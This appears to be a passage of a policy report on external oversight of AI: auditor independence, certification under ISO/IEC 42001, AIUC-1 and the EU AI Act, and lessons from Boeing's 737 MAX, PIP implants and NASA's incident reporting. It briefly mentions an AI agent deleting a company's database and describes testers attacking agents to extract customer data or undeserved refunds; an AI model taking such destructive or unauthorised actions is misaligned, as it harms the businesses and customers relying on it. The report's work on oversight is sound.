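
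Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested whether the supervisor made companies' financial reporting more credible. Oversight took effect at different times for different companies, depending on their financial year and when inspections of their auditor began. After it took effect, investors responded more strongly to a company's earnings news and traded more when the company filed its annual report. The staggered timing makes it less likely that some other event caused the change. But investors' responses reflect what they believe, so this is good evidence that trust in the accounts rose and only indirect evidence that the audits improved. The researchers in Gujarat could check the audits more directly, by measuring the pollution again.

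Serious audit failures continued after the US created the PCAOB to oversee auditors. Brundage and colleagues say that financial auditing slid into "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis, several years after the PCAOB was set up. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 when much of the cash it had reported turned out not to exist. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, had approved its accounts for years. Wirecard was listed in Germany, so it is not a fair test of the American inspections, but Germany had its own public overseer of auditors. An auditor can guard against invented cash by getting confirmation directly from the bank instead of relying on the client's documents. An AI auditor who receives a summary of a developer's logs faces the same choice between relying on the summary and checking the logs directly.

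### How AI evaluators depend on developers

According to Brundage and colleagues, only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI at the start of 2026. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Philanthropy and payments from AI companies funded most of this work.

An evaluator that refuses fees can still depend on a developer for access. Because developers take part voluntarily, an evaluator may worry that it will lose access to the next model if it writes a harsh report. Losing one client would hurt an accounting firm, but an evaluator shut out by two or three developers might have little left to evaluate. Evaluators can also come to depend on free computing credits, because long tests of large models are expensive and outside evaluators have a fraction of the developers' computing budgets. A developer that supplies credits can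 therefore influence how much testing takes place.

The small number of developers makes some ordinary safeguards hard to apply. In other fields, rules treat a client as a possible threat to an auditor's independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An auditor paid equally by every client would need seven clients to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit. There may be too few frontier developers for each auditor to have that many. Auditors could take on other kinds of work, but selling consulting to the same developers would recreate one of the problems at Andersen.

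People also move between the two sides. Miles Brundage ran policy work at OpenAI before founding AVERI. Former employees are useful because they know where a company keeps its records and which questions it would rather avoid. But they may also have friends there, hope to return or still own shares, which can be hard to sell quickly if the company is private.

Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving between audit firms and the companies they audit, in either direction. Lead auditors would hold no direct stake in the company, and other team members would disclose any stake they held. If a long cooling-off period left too few experts, a recent employee of the company could do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor. An audit firm could abuse this exception by appointing a lead auditor in name only while the subcontractor did the real work. Requiring lead auditors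 to sign their findings might help, as it has in financial auditing.

### What could carry over from Gujarat

Pooled fees look like the easiest part of the Gujarat package to copy. Developers would pay a levy into a fund, and an independent body would use it to pay the auditors. If developers ran the fund, they would still be in control. Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, regulators or business customers. Insurers have a strong interest in measuring risk accurately, but their losses are capped at the policy limit, so they have less reason to care about the worst catastrophes. The group recommends none of these arrangements yet because there is little evidence of how well they work, but it wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

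Random assignment would be harder for AI audits than for soot measurement, which many chemists can do. Few people can test whether a model would help design a weapon, and an auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems. For complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. A public body could keep a list of qualified teams and randomly assign one to each developer, perhaps every three years. The developer would have to be required to give that team proper access. Otherwise, it could undermine an auditor it disliked by answering slowly.

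Back-checks would also have to be more frequent. A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year. If each plant has a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that the team faces at least one is

1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 96%

If an overseer repeated one in five AI audits at random, an auditor that completes three large audits a year would have only about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of having at least one repeated. The overseer would have to repeat about two audits in three to match the Gujarat figure. That would be expensive, but the overseer could repeat selected parts of each audit instead. Developers would also have to preserve the exact version of the system that the first team examined.

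The accuracy bonus is the hardest part to transfer. A second pollution reading gives a fairly clear standard of accuracy, but two competent AI auditors can honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Paying auditors to agree with a second team would encourage them to guess what that team will say. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which the supervisor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An overseer of AI auditors could plant a known fault in a test copy of a system, or a false entry in a set of records. This would show whether auditors find that kind of fault, but not whether they would find other kinds that nobody had thought to plant.

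### Accreditation, oversight and legal protection

Gujarat's auditors had degrees and certificates and still misreported, so accreditation alone cannot solve the conflict of interest. But AI auditing also has a shortage of skill, and accreditation could help buyers recognise competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with specialist endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work. The group hopes this would draw in academics, who have many of the necessary skills and often less of a stake in the companies.

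METR, AVERI and six other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and says that payment should not depend on results. This is a useful start, but the standard is voluntary and the evaluators wrote it for themselves.

Brundage and colleagues propose a public supervisor that could enforce such rules. They model it on the PCAOB, as a non-profit that could pay more than a government department and so compete with the AI industry for staff. Government would approve its standards. To stop any one government or industry from controlling it, several governments could appoint board members, and many members would come from outside both AI and auditing. If the supervisor had second teams repeat some audits, frequent disagreement would suggest that the methods are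 unreliable, but agreement would not prove the auditors right, since both teams could miss the same problem.

Auditors and independent researchers may also need legal protection. A developer whose share price fell after a critical audit might sue the auditor. Even an auditor confident of winning might not be able to afford the case, so it could sensibly decline to examine the riskiest systems. Independent researchers can break a developer's terms of service by testing a model's safeguards, and the developer may suspend their accounts or threaten legal action.

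A "safe harbour" would protect people who test in good faith under published rules, report weaknesses responsibly and do not misuse what they find. Developers could promise much of this without waiting for a law. But the protection has to be limited, because if neither the developer nor the auditor were liable for harm within the scope of an audit, victims would have nobody to sue and a careless auditor would have less reason to improve.

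### Britain's roadmap

In September 2025 the UK government published a plan to raise the quality of the assurance market. It considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use (such as a test for bias) and accrediting firms, and decided to begin with individuals.

The government judged the market too immature for the other two routes. Certifying a process could suggest a consensus on good practice that does not yet exist, and would make it harder for firms to update their methods. Certification can also be slow, taking six months to a year on average under an established cybersecurity scheme. Accreditation needs standards to assess firms against, and few exist for AI. UKAS, the national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for those who certify companies' AI management systems, but this covers only a small part of the market.

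The plan's first step, a consortium to lay the foundations of a profession, launched in June 2026 (techUK, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, 2026). BCS, the computing institute that leads it, lists the Ada Lovelace Institute, UKAS and the national standards body among the consortium's members in *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The consortium has an initial one-year term to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills assurers need and map the information they need from companies.

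Work on all three was still under way in September, according to *One year on* (2026), the programme for a meeting held by the technology trade association techUK. The government had also promised an £11 million innovation fund that would take applications from spring 2026, but the September programme still describes it as about to open or just opening. The National Physical Laboratory has launched a Centre for AI Measurement to develop better ways of comparing systems.

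The UK government lists quality, skills, access to information and innovation as the market's four main problems. It does not list the auditor's dependence on its client, which looks like a serious omission given what happened in Gujarat. A code of ethics may help an auditor refuse a client's request to soften a finding, but the client can still hire someone else next year.

### The White House accord

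Leading AI companies in the United States agreed in September 2026 to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord leaves a large gap because it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm to judge controls that the firm helped design, or agree a scope that leaves out the main risks.

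Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Desai also wants the requirements to be affordable for smaller developers. Schellman, the firm Desai runs, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules about who can do the work. Still, the gap in the accord is real, and much of what Desai recommends resembles what Brundage and colleagues propose.

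These measures would make a poor assessor easier to recognise, but a developer could still choose among the qualified firms and drop one that reported bad news. Without waiting for a law, signatories could reduce that risk by appointing an assessor for a fixed term of several years, paying in advance and giving up the right to block publication except to protect sensitive details.

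## Certification against a standard

A certificate summarizes a long examination in one formal statement, so a hospital or a shop can rely on the result without understanding an audit report. But buyers can rarely tell from the certificate what the examiner accepted without checking or what the standard left out.

### From a written standard to a valid certificate

Certification usually works like this:

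1. A standards body, in practice a committee of companies, officials and specialists, writes the requirements.
2. An accreditation body checks that a certifier is competent and impartial enough to apply them.
3. The certifier examines the product or the organisation, by testing samples, reading documents or visiting the site.
4. If the result is good enough, the certifier issues a certificate that names the standard, the thing it covers and an expiry date.
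5. The certifier comes back at intervals, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) puts two layers between the standard and the certificate: an agreed procedure for assessing each requirement, and agreed tools and measures for carrying out the assessment. Even when a law requires a system to be fair and a standard defines fairness, two certifiers who measure it differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same system. Agarwal and Nene count the lack of assessment procedures among the main gaps in AI governance.

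*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Germany's national accreditation body, explains that an accreditor approves a certifier only for a specific activity. Separate international standards cover bodies that certify products and bodies that certify management systems. A certifier accredited only for management systems has not shown that it can assess the technology.

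### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Product certification covers properties of the product itself, such as whether a kettle's casing stays insulated when wet. For management-system certification, an auditor instead examines the organisation, checking for example whether the kettle factory has a procedure for finding faults and follows it. A good procedure makes good kettles more likely, but the auditor can award the certificate without testing a kettle.

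ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first management system standard for AI. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. The certifier reads the organisation's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether practice matches them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a visit each year in between.

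Suppose the company that sells the refund agent holds one. The online shop could learn this much from it:

| The shop's question | What the certificate shows |
|---|---|
| Does the certificate cover this agent? | Only if its statement of scope does |
| Is someone at the vendor responsible for AI risks? | Yes, within that scope |
| Has the vendor considered how the agent might harm customers? | It has a process for doing so, and the certifier saw examples |
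| Is the vendor's idea of an acceptable risk sensible? | Very little, because the vendor sets its own threshold |
| How often does the agent pay a refund it shouldn't? | Nothing |
| Did last week's update make it worse? | Only that the vendor has a procedure for managing changes |

A company can follow its procedures, release a model that behaves badly and keep its certificate. In January 2025, Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification by the assessor Schellman. PocketOS could not have used that certification to predict whether an agent running on Claude would delete its database. The certificate still has some value, since a vendor that keeps records and reviews its failures will probably find a fault sooner than one that does neither.

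### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" AI system must show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. High-risk systems fall into two groups. Some are products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, or safety components of those products. Others appear on a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. For some systems, the provider needs an assessment by a notified body, which is an outside certifier designated by a national authority.

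The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these rules and changed some of them. The position is now as follows:

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance or recognising emotions | A notified body, unless the provider applies harmonised standards or official substitutes in full and chooses to assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
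| The other listed uses | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the law on that product requires, which is often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Whoever machinery law requires, once the Commission has added AI requirements to it | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on sale when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A public supervisor, rather than a private notified body, assesses biometric systems that need outside assessment and that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use.

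A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants will check its own work under the internal control procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*. It reviews its management system and technical documents and declares that they comply. Jacobs and colleagues object that this happens once, with no equivalent of a notified body's continuing surveillance. One possible remedy, described on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, is that the Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies to do more.

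For AI in regulated products, the original Act relied on whatever procedure the older product law used. Some of those procedures test a sample product without examining how the company is run, which Jacobs and colleagues think is inadequate for a system that changes or behaves unpredictably. They also warned that the Commission's draft amendments would let some certifiers examine only the organisation. The final text avoids both problems by adding an assessment of the management system and keeping the examination of the technical documents.

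EU law seems to leave another gap for most custom-made medical devices, including some whose failure could kill. AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the product law requires third-party assessment, and these devices are exempt from that requirement. Jacobs and colleagues call this a failure of legislative design. Accreditors have a professional interest in more outside assessment, but the gap follows from the wording of the law, and the preamble to the 2026 amendments restates the rule that causes it.

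#### Harmonised standards

The Act's requirements are broad, and most providers will want something more specific to follow. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission then lists them in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a provider who follows a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers, but they can still find that a system breaks the law.

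The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The first standard, EN 18286, took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN and CENELEC, which wrote the standard, say in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything". The standard covers the provider's quality management system, so a company that follows it gains no presumption that its product is accurate, robust or secure.

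The delay affects biometrics most directly. A provider of high-risk biometric systems can avoid assessment by a notified body only by applying harmonised standards, or substitutes written by the Commission, for the Act's technical requirements. If neither exists in December 2027, every such provider will need that outside assessment.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate carries no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The EU's AI Office said in 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act, according to adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

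The people who write a harmonised standard decide in practice much of what the law requires, so it matters who they are. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators have certified aircraft designs for about a century. Aviation's worst recent failure, the Boeing 737 MAX, began with a change to an old design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the 737 in 1967. Boeing presented the MAX as an amended version, so the review concentrated on what was new.

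The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every calculation, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans for the MAX. In an internal Boeing survey that year, which a congressional committee later published, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure.

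The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only in extreme manoeuvres at high speed and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended it to lower speeds. It could now move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and a reading from one sensor was enough to trigger it.

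The transportation department's Inspector General found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, but that key certification engineers, and the officials who decide how much training pilots need, said they did not. Boeing had asked the training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed, believing it was still the milder version. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid extra training, because airlines wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without time in a simulator.

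Boeing also assumed in its safety analysis that a pilot would recognise a false activation and start correcting it within about four seconds. In 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that the MAX fleet might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019 the same failure caused an Ethiopian Airlines flight to crash, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX only after the second crash, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20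 months.

In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them the following year. In any case, deception can't be the whole explanation, because the FAA's own flight-test staff had the information and nobody made sure it reached the people whose decisions depended on it.

Congress reformed the system in December 2020 but kept delegation. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about their designs to the FAA, including systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves the employees who act for it, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. The FAA also cannot delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

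Despite all this, aircraft certification looks like a success over the long run. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague estimated that one airline passenger died per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk was about 39 times lower in the second period, even though it includes both MAX crashes. Better engines, training and accident investigation also contributed, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from certification.

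### PIP breast implants

Certifying a design does not protect users if the manufacturer builds something else. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had its breast implants certified with an approved medical silicone, but filled most of those it sold with a cheaper industrial gel. Around 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

The certifier was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company that PIP had hired as its notified body. European law required it to assess PIP's quality system, examine the design documents and check periodically that PIP was following its own procedures. It had the power to make unannounced visits and to test implants, but no general duty to do either.

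TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced every one. PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before the inspectors arrived and showed them records that described the approved gel. The inspectors never examined the company's business records or ordered tests on implants. Invoices would have shown that PIP bought far too little of the approved gel to fill the implants it sold. French officials uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

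PIP went into liquidation and its founder went to prison, so many of the women sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, that a notified body has no general obligation to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. The court left it to each country's law to decide when a negligent certifier is liable. French courts contradicted one another for years before the Paris court of appeal held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

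The EU's medical device regulation, which took effect in 2021, closed the gap that PIP had used. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples. For the riskiest devices, they must also, where appropriate, compare the quantity of material a company has bought with the number of devices it has made. Comparing an AI developer's use of computing power with the training runs it has declared is much the same check.

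The rules also leave notified bodies with an old incentive to please the companies that hire them. A manufacturer can generally choose its notified body, and the AI Act gives most providers of biometric systems the same choice. The 2026 amendments make one exception, for a company that builds such a system on its own general-purpose model. In that case, the Commission is responsible for the outside assessment and entrusts it to a notified body that acts on the Commission's behalf. The company still pays for the assessment, but it no longer appears to be the notified body's client.

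### Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began in Chicago in 1894, when electric wiring was new and often caught fire. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, persuaded fire insurers to fund a laboratory that would test electrical equipment. UL went on to write safety standards, test samples against them and let manufacturers put its mark on products that passed.

After UL certifies a product, its inspectors visit the factory without warning, usually several times a year, and compare what is coming off the production line with the description of the sample that passed. Such visits would have made it much harder for PIP to hide the gel.

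UL has lasted more than 130 years, and American electrical codes commonly require equipment that carries its mark or an equivalent one. The number of fires it has prevented is hard to prove because wiring rules, circuit breakers and fire services improved over the same period. Manufacturers pay UL, so it has the usual conflict of interest. But it operates under favourable conditions. Its standards set specific requirements, a laboratory can check whether a product meets them by overheating or short-circuiting it, and two toasters built to the same design behave in much the same way.

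AI systems lack most of these advantages. Girish Nadkarni, the chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, told Fathom that traditional assurance suits products that respond identically to the same input "100 times out of 100". Nadkarni believes agents also need continuous controls.

### Certificates for products that change

Certifiers have two obvious but bad options for handling updates. They can demand a new assessment for every change, which discourages manufacturers from fixing faults, or ignore changes until the certificate expires. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has developed a third option called a predetermined change control plan. In 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve such plans, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

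The manufacturer submits the plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the method for developing and testing each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking approval again, as long as the device keeps the same intended use. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

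For a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans, the plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new kinds of scanner, as long as each new version still finds at least 95% of bleeds in a test set that the developers never see. The FDA would have approved the rule for making later versions as well as the first version.

If the plan instead compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a drop of up to one percentage point, a program that started at 95% could fall to 85% after ten updates, even though every update passed. Comparing each version with the original prevents this. The test set can also become outdated as hospitals and patients change, or leak into training if the developers use it too often.

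The AI Act has a similar provision. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but for systems that keep learning after sale, changes the provider described in advance in the technical documents don't count as substantial modifications.

These plans suit a manufacturer that controls its own model and knows roughly what it will change, but they fit poorly when a company's product runs on someone else's general-purpose model. The developer of the model behind the hospital's discharge tool might replace it with a few weeks' notice, and nobody could have described in advance how the new model would differ. The tool's maker could still commit to repeating a fixed set of tests before switching, but it would learn only about the failures those tests cover.

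### AIUC-1 and standards for agents

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025 and also sells insurance tied to the certificate. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor checks the applicant's controls, and testers attack its agent to see whether it leaks data, invents answers or takes actions it shouldn't. A certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests at least every quarter.

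This is closer to product certification than ISO/IEC 42001 is, because somebody tests the agent itself. For the refund agent, testers could send messages designed to extract a customer's address or an undeserved refund, and the shop would learn things about the agent's behaviour that it couldn't learn from reviewing procedures. Testing quarterly also helps because agents change quickly, though an agent updated weekly will go through about a dozen versions between rounds.

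Like any tests, certification tests can miss rare failures, and their results apply only to the configuration tested. If a vendor earns a certificate for an agent that cannot pay out more than £100, and a shop raises the limit to £5,000, the certificate is of little use in judging the risk the shop is now taking. Like an audit finding, a certificate should list the conditions it depends on.

The scheme is young, and its success will depend partly on whether the company ever refuses to certify an applicant. Dave Garland, a property-technology investor, told Fathom that a paid badge from a firm that "rubber-stamped a constrained demo" is marketing. A buyer could ask how many applicants failed, what they had to fix, and whether anyone has lost a certificate.

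### Licensed independent verifiers

Some reformers want governments to license the certifiers. Fathom promotes independent verification organisations, which are expert bodies separate from the AI industry. A government would decide which outcomes matter, such as an acceptable level of risk to children who use a chatbot. Licensed verifiers would compete to develop ways of testing for those outcomes, and the government could withdraw the licences of those that do poor work. Fathom says bills to set up such bodies have advanced in Virginia and Connecticut.

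European standards bodies have had more than three years to write harmonised standards for high-risk AI and have produced one. Verifiers that could revise their own tests would be more likely to keep up with the technology, and officials would not need to understand every method in detail.

They would still have to recognise a bad one, and a licence alone would not stop verifiers that compete for clients from being lenient, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat were. The licensing authority would have to retest some of the systems that verifiers had passed, or at least follow what happened to them in use.

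Legal protection is the most contentious part of certification. The original version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given developers certified by a licensed private body a defence against some lawsuits over injuries caused by their AI. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and honest ones some certainty about their liability. But PIP held a valid certificate for years while it was filling implants with industrial gel. If the certificate had also protected PIP from patients' lawsuits, patients would have depended even more on a certifier that had never looked at the company's invoices.

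## Incident reporting in aviation and medicine

PIP kept its certificate until surgeons reported that too many of its implants were rupturing. People who use or work with a product can notice failures that auditors and certifiers have missed. Their knowledge helps others only if they recognise the failure, have a reason to report it and can reach someone who will act on it. Aviation solved much of this problem in the 1970s. Medicine has had more trouble, and its difficulties look more like those of AI.

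### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. About 44 miles out, a controller cleared it for the approach. The crew took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet. On the way down, the captain noticed that their chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the area, but the crew decided that the clearance overrode it. According to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, the controller expected the pilots to keep clear of high ground, while the pilots expected the controller to give them an altitude limit if they needed one. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

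Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported it through United's new internal scheme for anonymous reports, and the airline warned its other pilots. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) adds that the FAA also heard about the near miss, but nobody had an established way to pass such a warning to other airlines.

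The lack of a channel was only part of the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that the FAA had not acted in time, although it had known for several years that pilots and controllers were misunderstanding each other's terms.

### Why NASA receives the reports

The FAA started its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975 and promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a NASA paper, recounts that pilots and others had misgivings because the agency asking them to admit mistakes also punished mistakes. The FAA therefore asked NASA to take over, since NASA does aviation research and cannot fine anyone or suspend a pilot's licence.

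NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for it and NASA runs it. Its analysts include active and retired pilots, as well as retired controllers and mechanics, but NASA does not let them hold ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

### One report from start to finish

In 2023 ASRS warned Los Angeles airport about confusing ground markings. Suppose the warning began with a pilot who, in heavy rain, nearly turned onto pavement that was not in use. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the system would handle the pilot's report:

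1. The pilot fills in a form online or on paper. A strip at the top holds the pilot's name and contact details, and the rest describes the event.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. They group it with any other reports of the same event.
3. An analyst may telephone the pilot to clear up a detail, such as how visible the markings were.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy. Analysts also remove anything else that could identify the people involved.
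5. If the report describes a hazard, ASRS sends an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it.
6. Analysts code and check the reports they select for fuller study, and add them to a public database. NASA destroys the originals.

According to the FAA's *Business Rules* for the data, less than 20% of reports enter the database. ASRS can't order anyone to fix a hazard, so an alert works only if its recipient cooperates. In this case the airport replied that its markings met the standards but could be hard to see in bad weather. It promised to enlarge the painted X on the unused pavement and move it closer to the runway.

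### The limits of immunity

The FAA may not use an ASRS report, or information derived from one, to penalise anybody, except where the report concerns a crime or an accident. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way, for example from a controller, and open a case. The pilot can then produce the stamped strip. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

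- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
- No FAA enforcement action has found that the pilot committed a violation in the five years before the event.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when they became aware of it or should have.

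Only the pilot holds proof of submitting the report, so NASA has no list of names that the FAA or a court could demand. The FAA said in 2021 that nobody had ever breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

### What the reports have changed

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent just over half the reports, while controllers and mechanics sent about 3% each.

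The system is also cheap. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, NASA expects about 126,000 reports a year and estimates that processing them costs roughly $3 million, or $24 a report. Airlines forward 85% of these reports from their own internal schemes, so a warning like United's in 1974 can now reach the rest of the industry.

NASA says the reports contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical phases of flight. It also credits them with a key part in developing crew resource management, which trains crews to work together and question one another, and with early work on collision-avoidance equipment. Most fixes are smaller. In 2023, for instance, an alert led the FAA to correct a chart that showed a different direction for a holding pattern than the controllers' version did.

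NASA is describing its own successes here, though it also says that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) credits ASRS with contributing to a 95% fall in commercial aviation deaths over two decades. That figure is little evidence of the effect of reporting, because so much else improved. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA also made airlines install equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The agency considers this the most significant change to come out of the accident.

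### Why the reports cannot give an accident rate

To calculate a rate, you need the number of events and the exposure, meaning the amount of flying in which they could have happened. ASRS has only the events that people chose to report. Suppose two airlines make the same number of flights, and pilots file 50 reports of near misses at the first and 10 at the second. If pilots reported half of the near misses at the first airline but only one in 20 at the second, the first had 100 near misses and the second had 200, twice as many despite having fewer reports.

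Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Monthly reports have risen about 25-fold since the 1970s, but nobody interprets this as a 25-fold rise in danger. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic kept most aircraft on the ground. The FAA warns against using the data to measure trends, partly because awareness of the system and willingness to report vary between groups. Most reports are also unverified, and comparisons with flight recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence.

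NASA tried to measure event rates separately by surveying pilots. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that valid conclusions about a population require a probability sample, in which participants are selected by chance. Such a sample doesn't ensure that participants answer accurately, however, and the assessment also found that many of the event counts pilots gave were implausibly high.

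An ASRS report is still good evidence that a type of failure can happen. A single report was, or could have been, enough to get the X repainted in Los Angeles.

### Mandatory and voluntary reports

ASRS supplements legally required reports. American aircraft operators must notify the NTSB of accidents and certain serious incidents, and its investigators decide what to examine. This legal duty works fairly well for crashes, which an airline can hardly hide. It works badly for a near miss that only two pilots know about, because the threat of punishment gives them another reason to keep quiet. Mature systems use both kinds of reporting. Mandatory reports provide a more complete record of the worst events, including those the people responsible would rather hide, while voluntary reports reveal the far more numerous mistakes that nearly caused such events.

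A duty to report can fail if nobody checks that people comply. In *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined 94 cases in which hospitals had recorded harm to a patient. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of these cases to an outside body, but they reported only 5. They voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79. The duty may have increased reporting, but the numbers are small and the two groups involved different kinds of harm. Nursing homes did somewhat better, but failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and put a resident in hospital, according to a title in the list of studies on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page.

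### Hospitals that collected reports and learned little

The 94 cases came from a larger study of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. All were on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, and the inspector general's reviewers found 299 harm events among them. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of those events. The hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems had missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had picked up another 16%. They had definitely picked up the remaining 94, or 35%.

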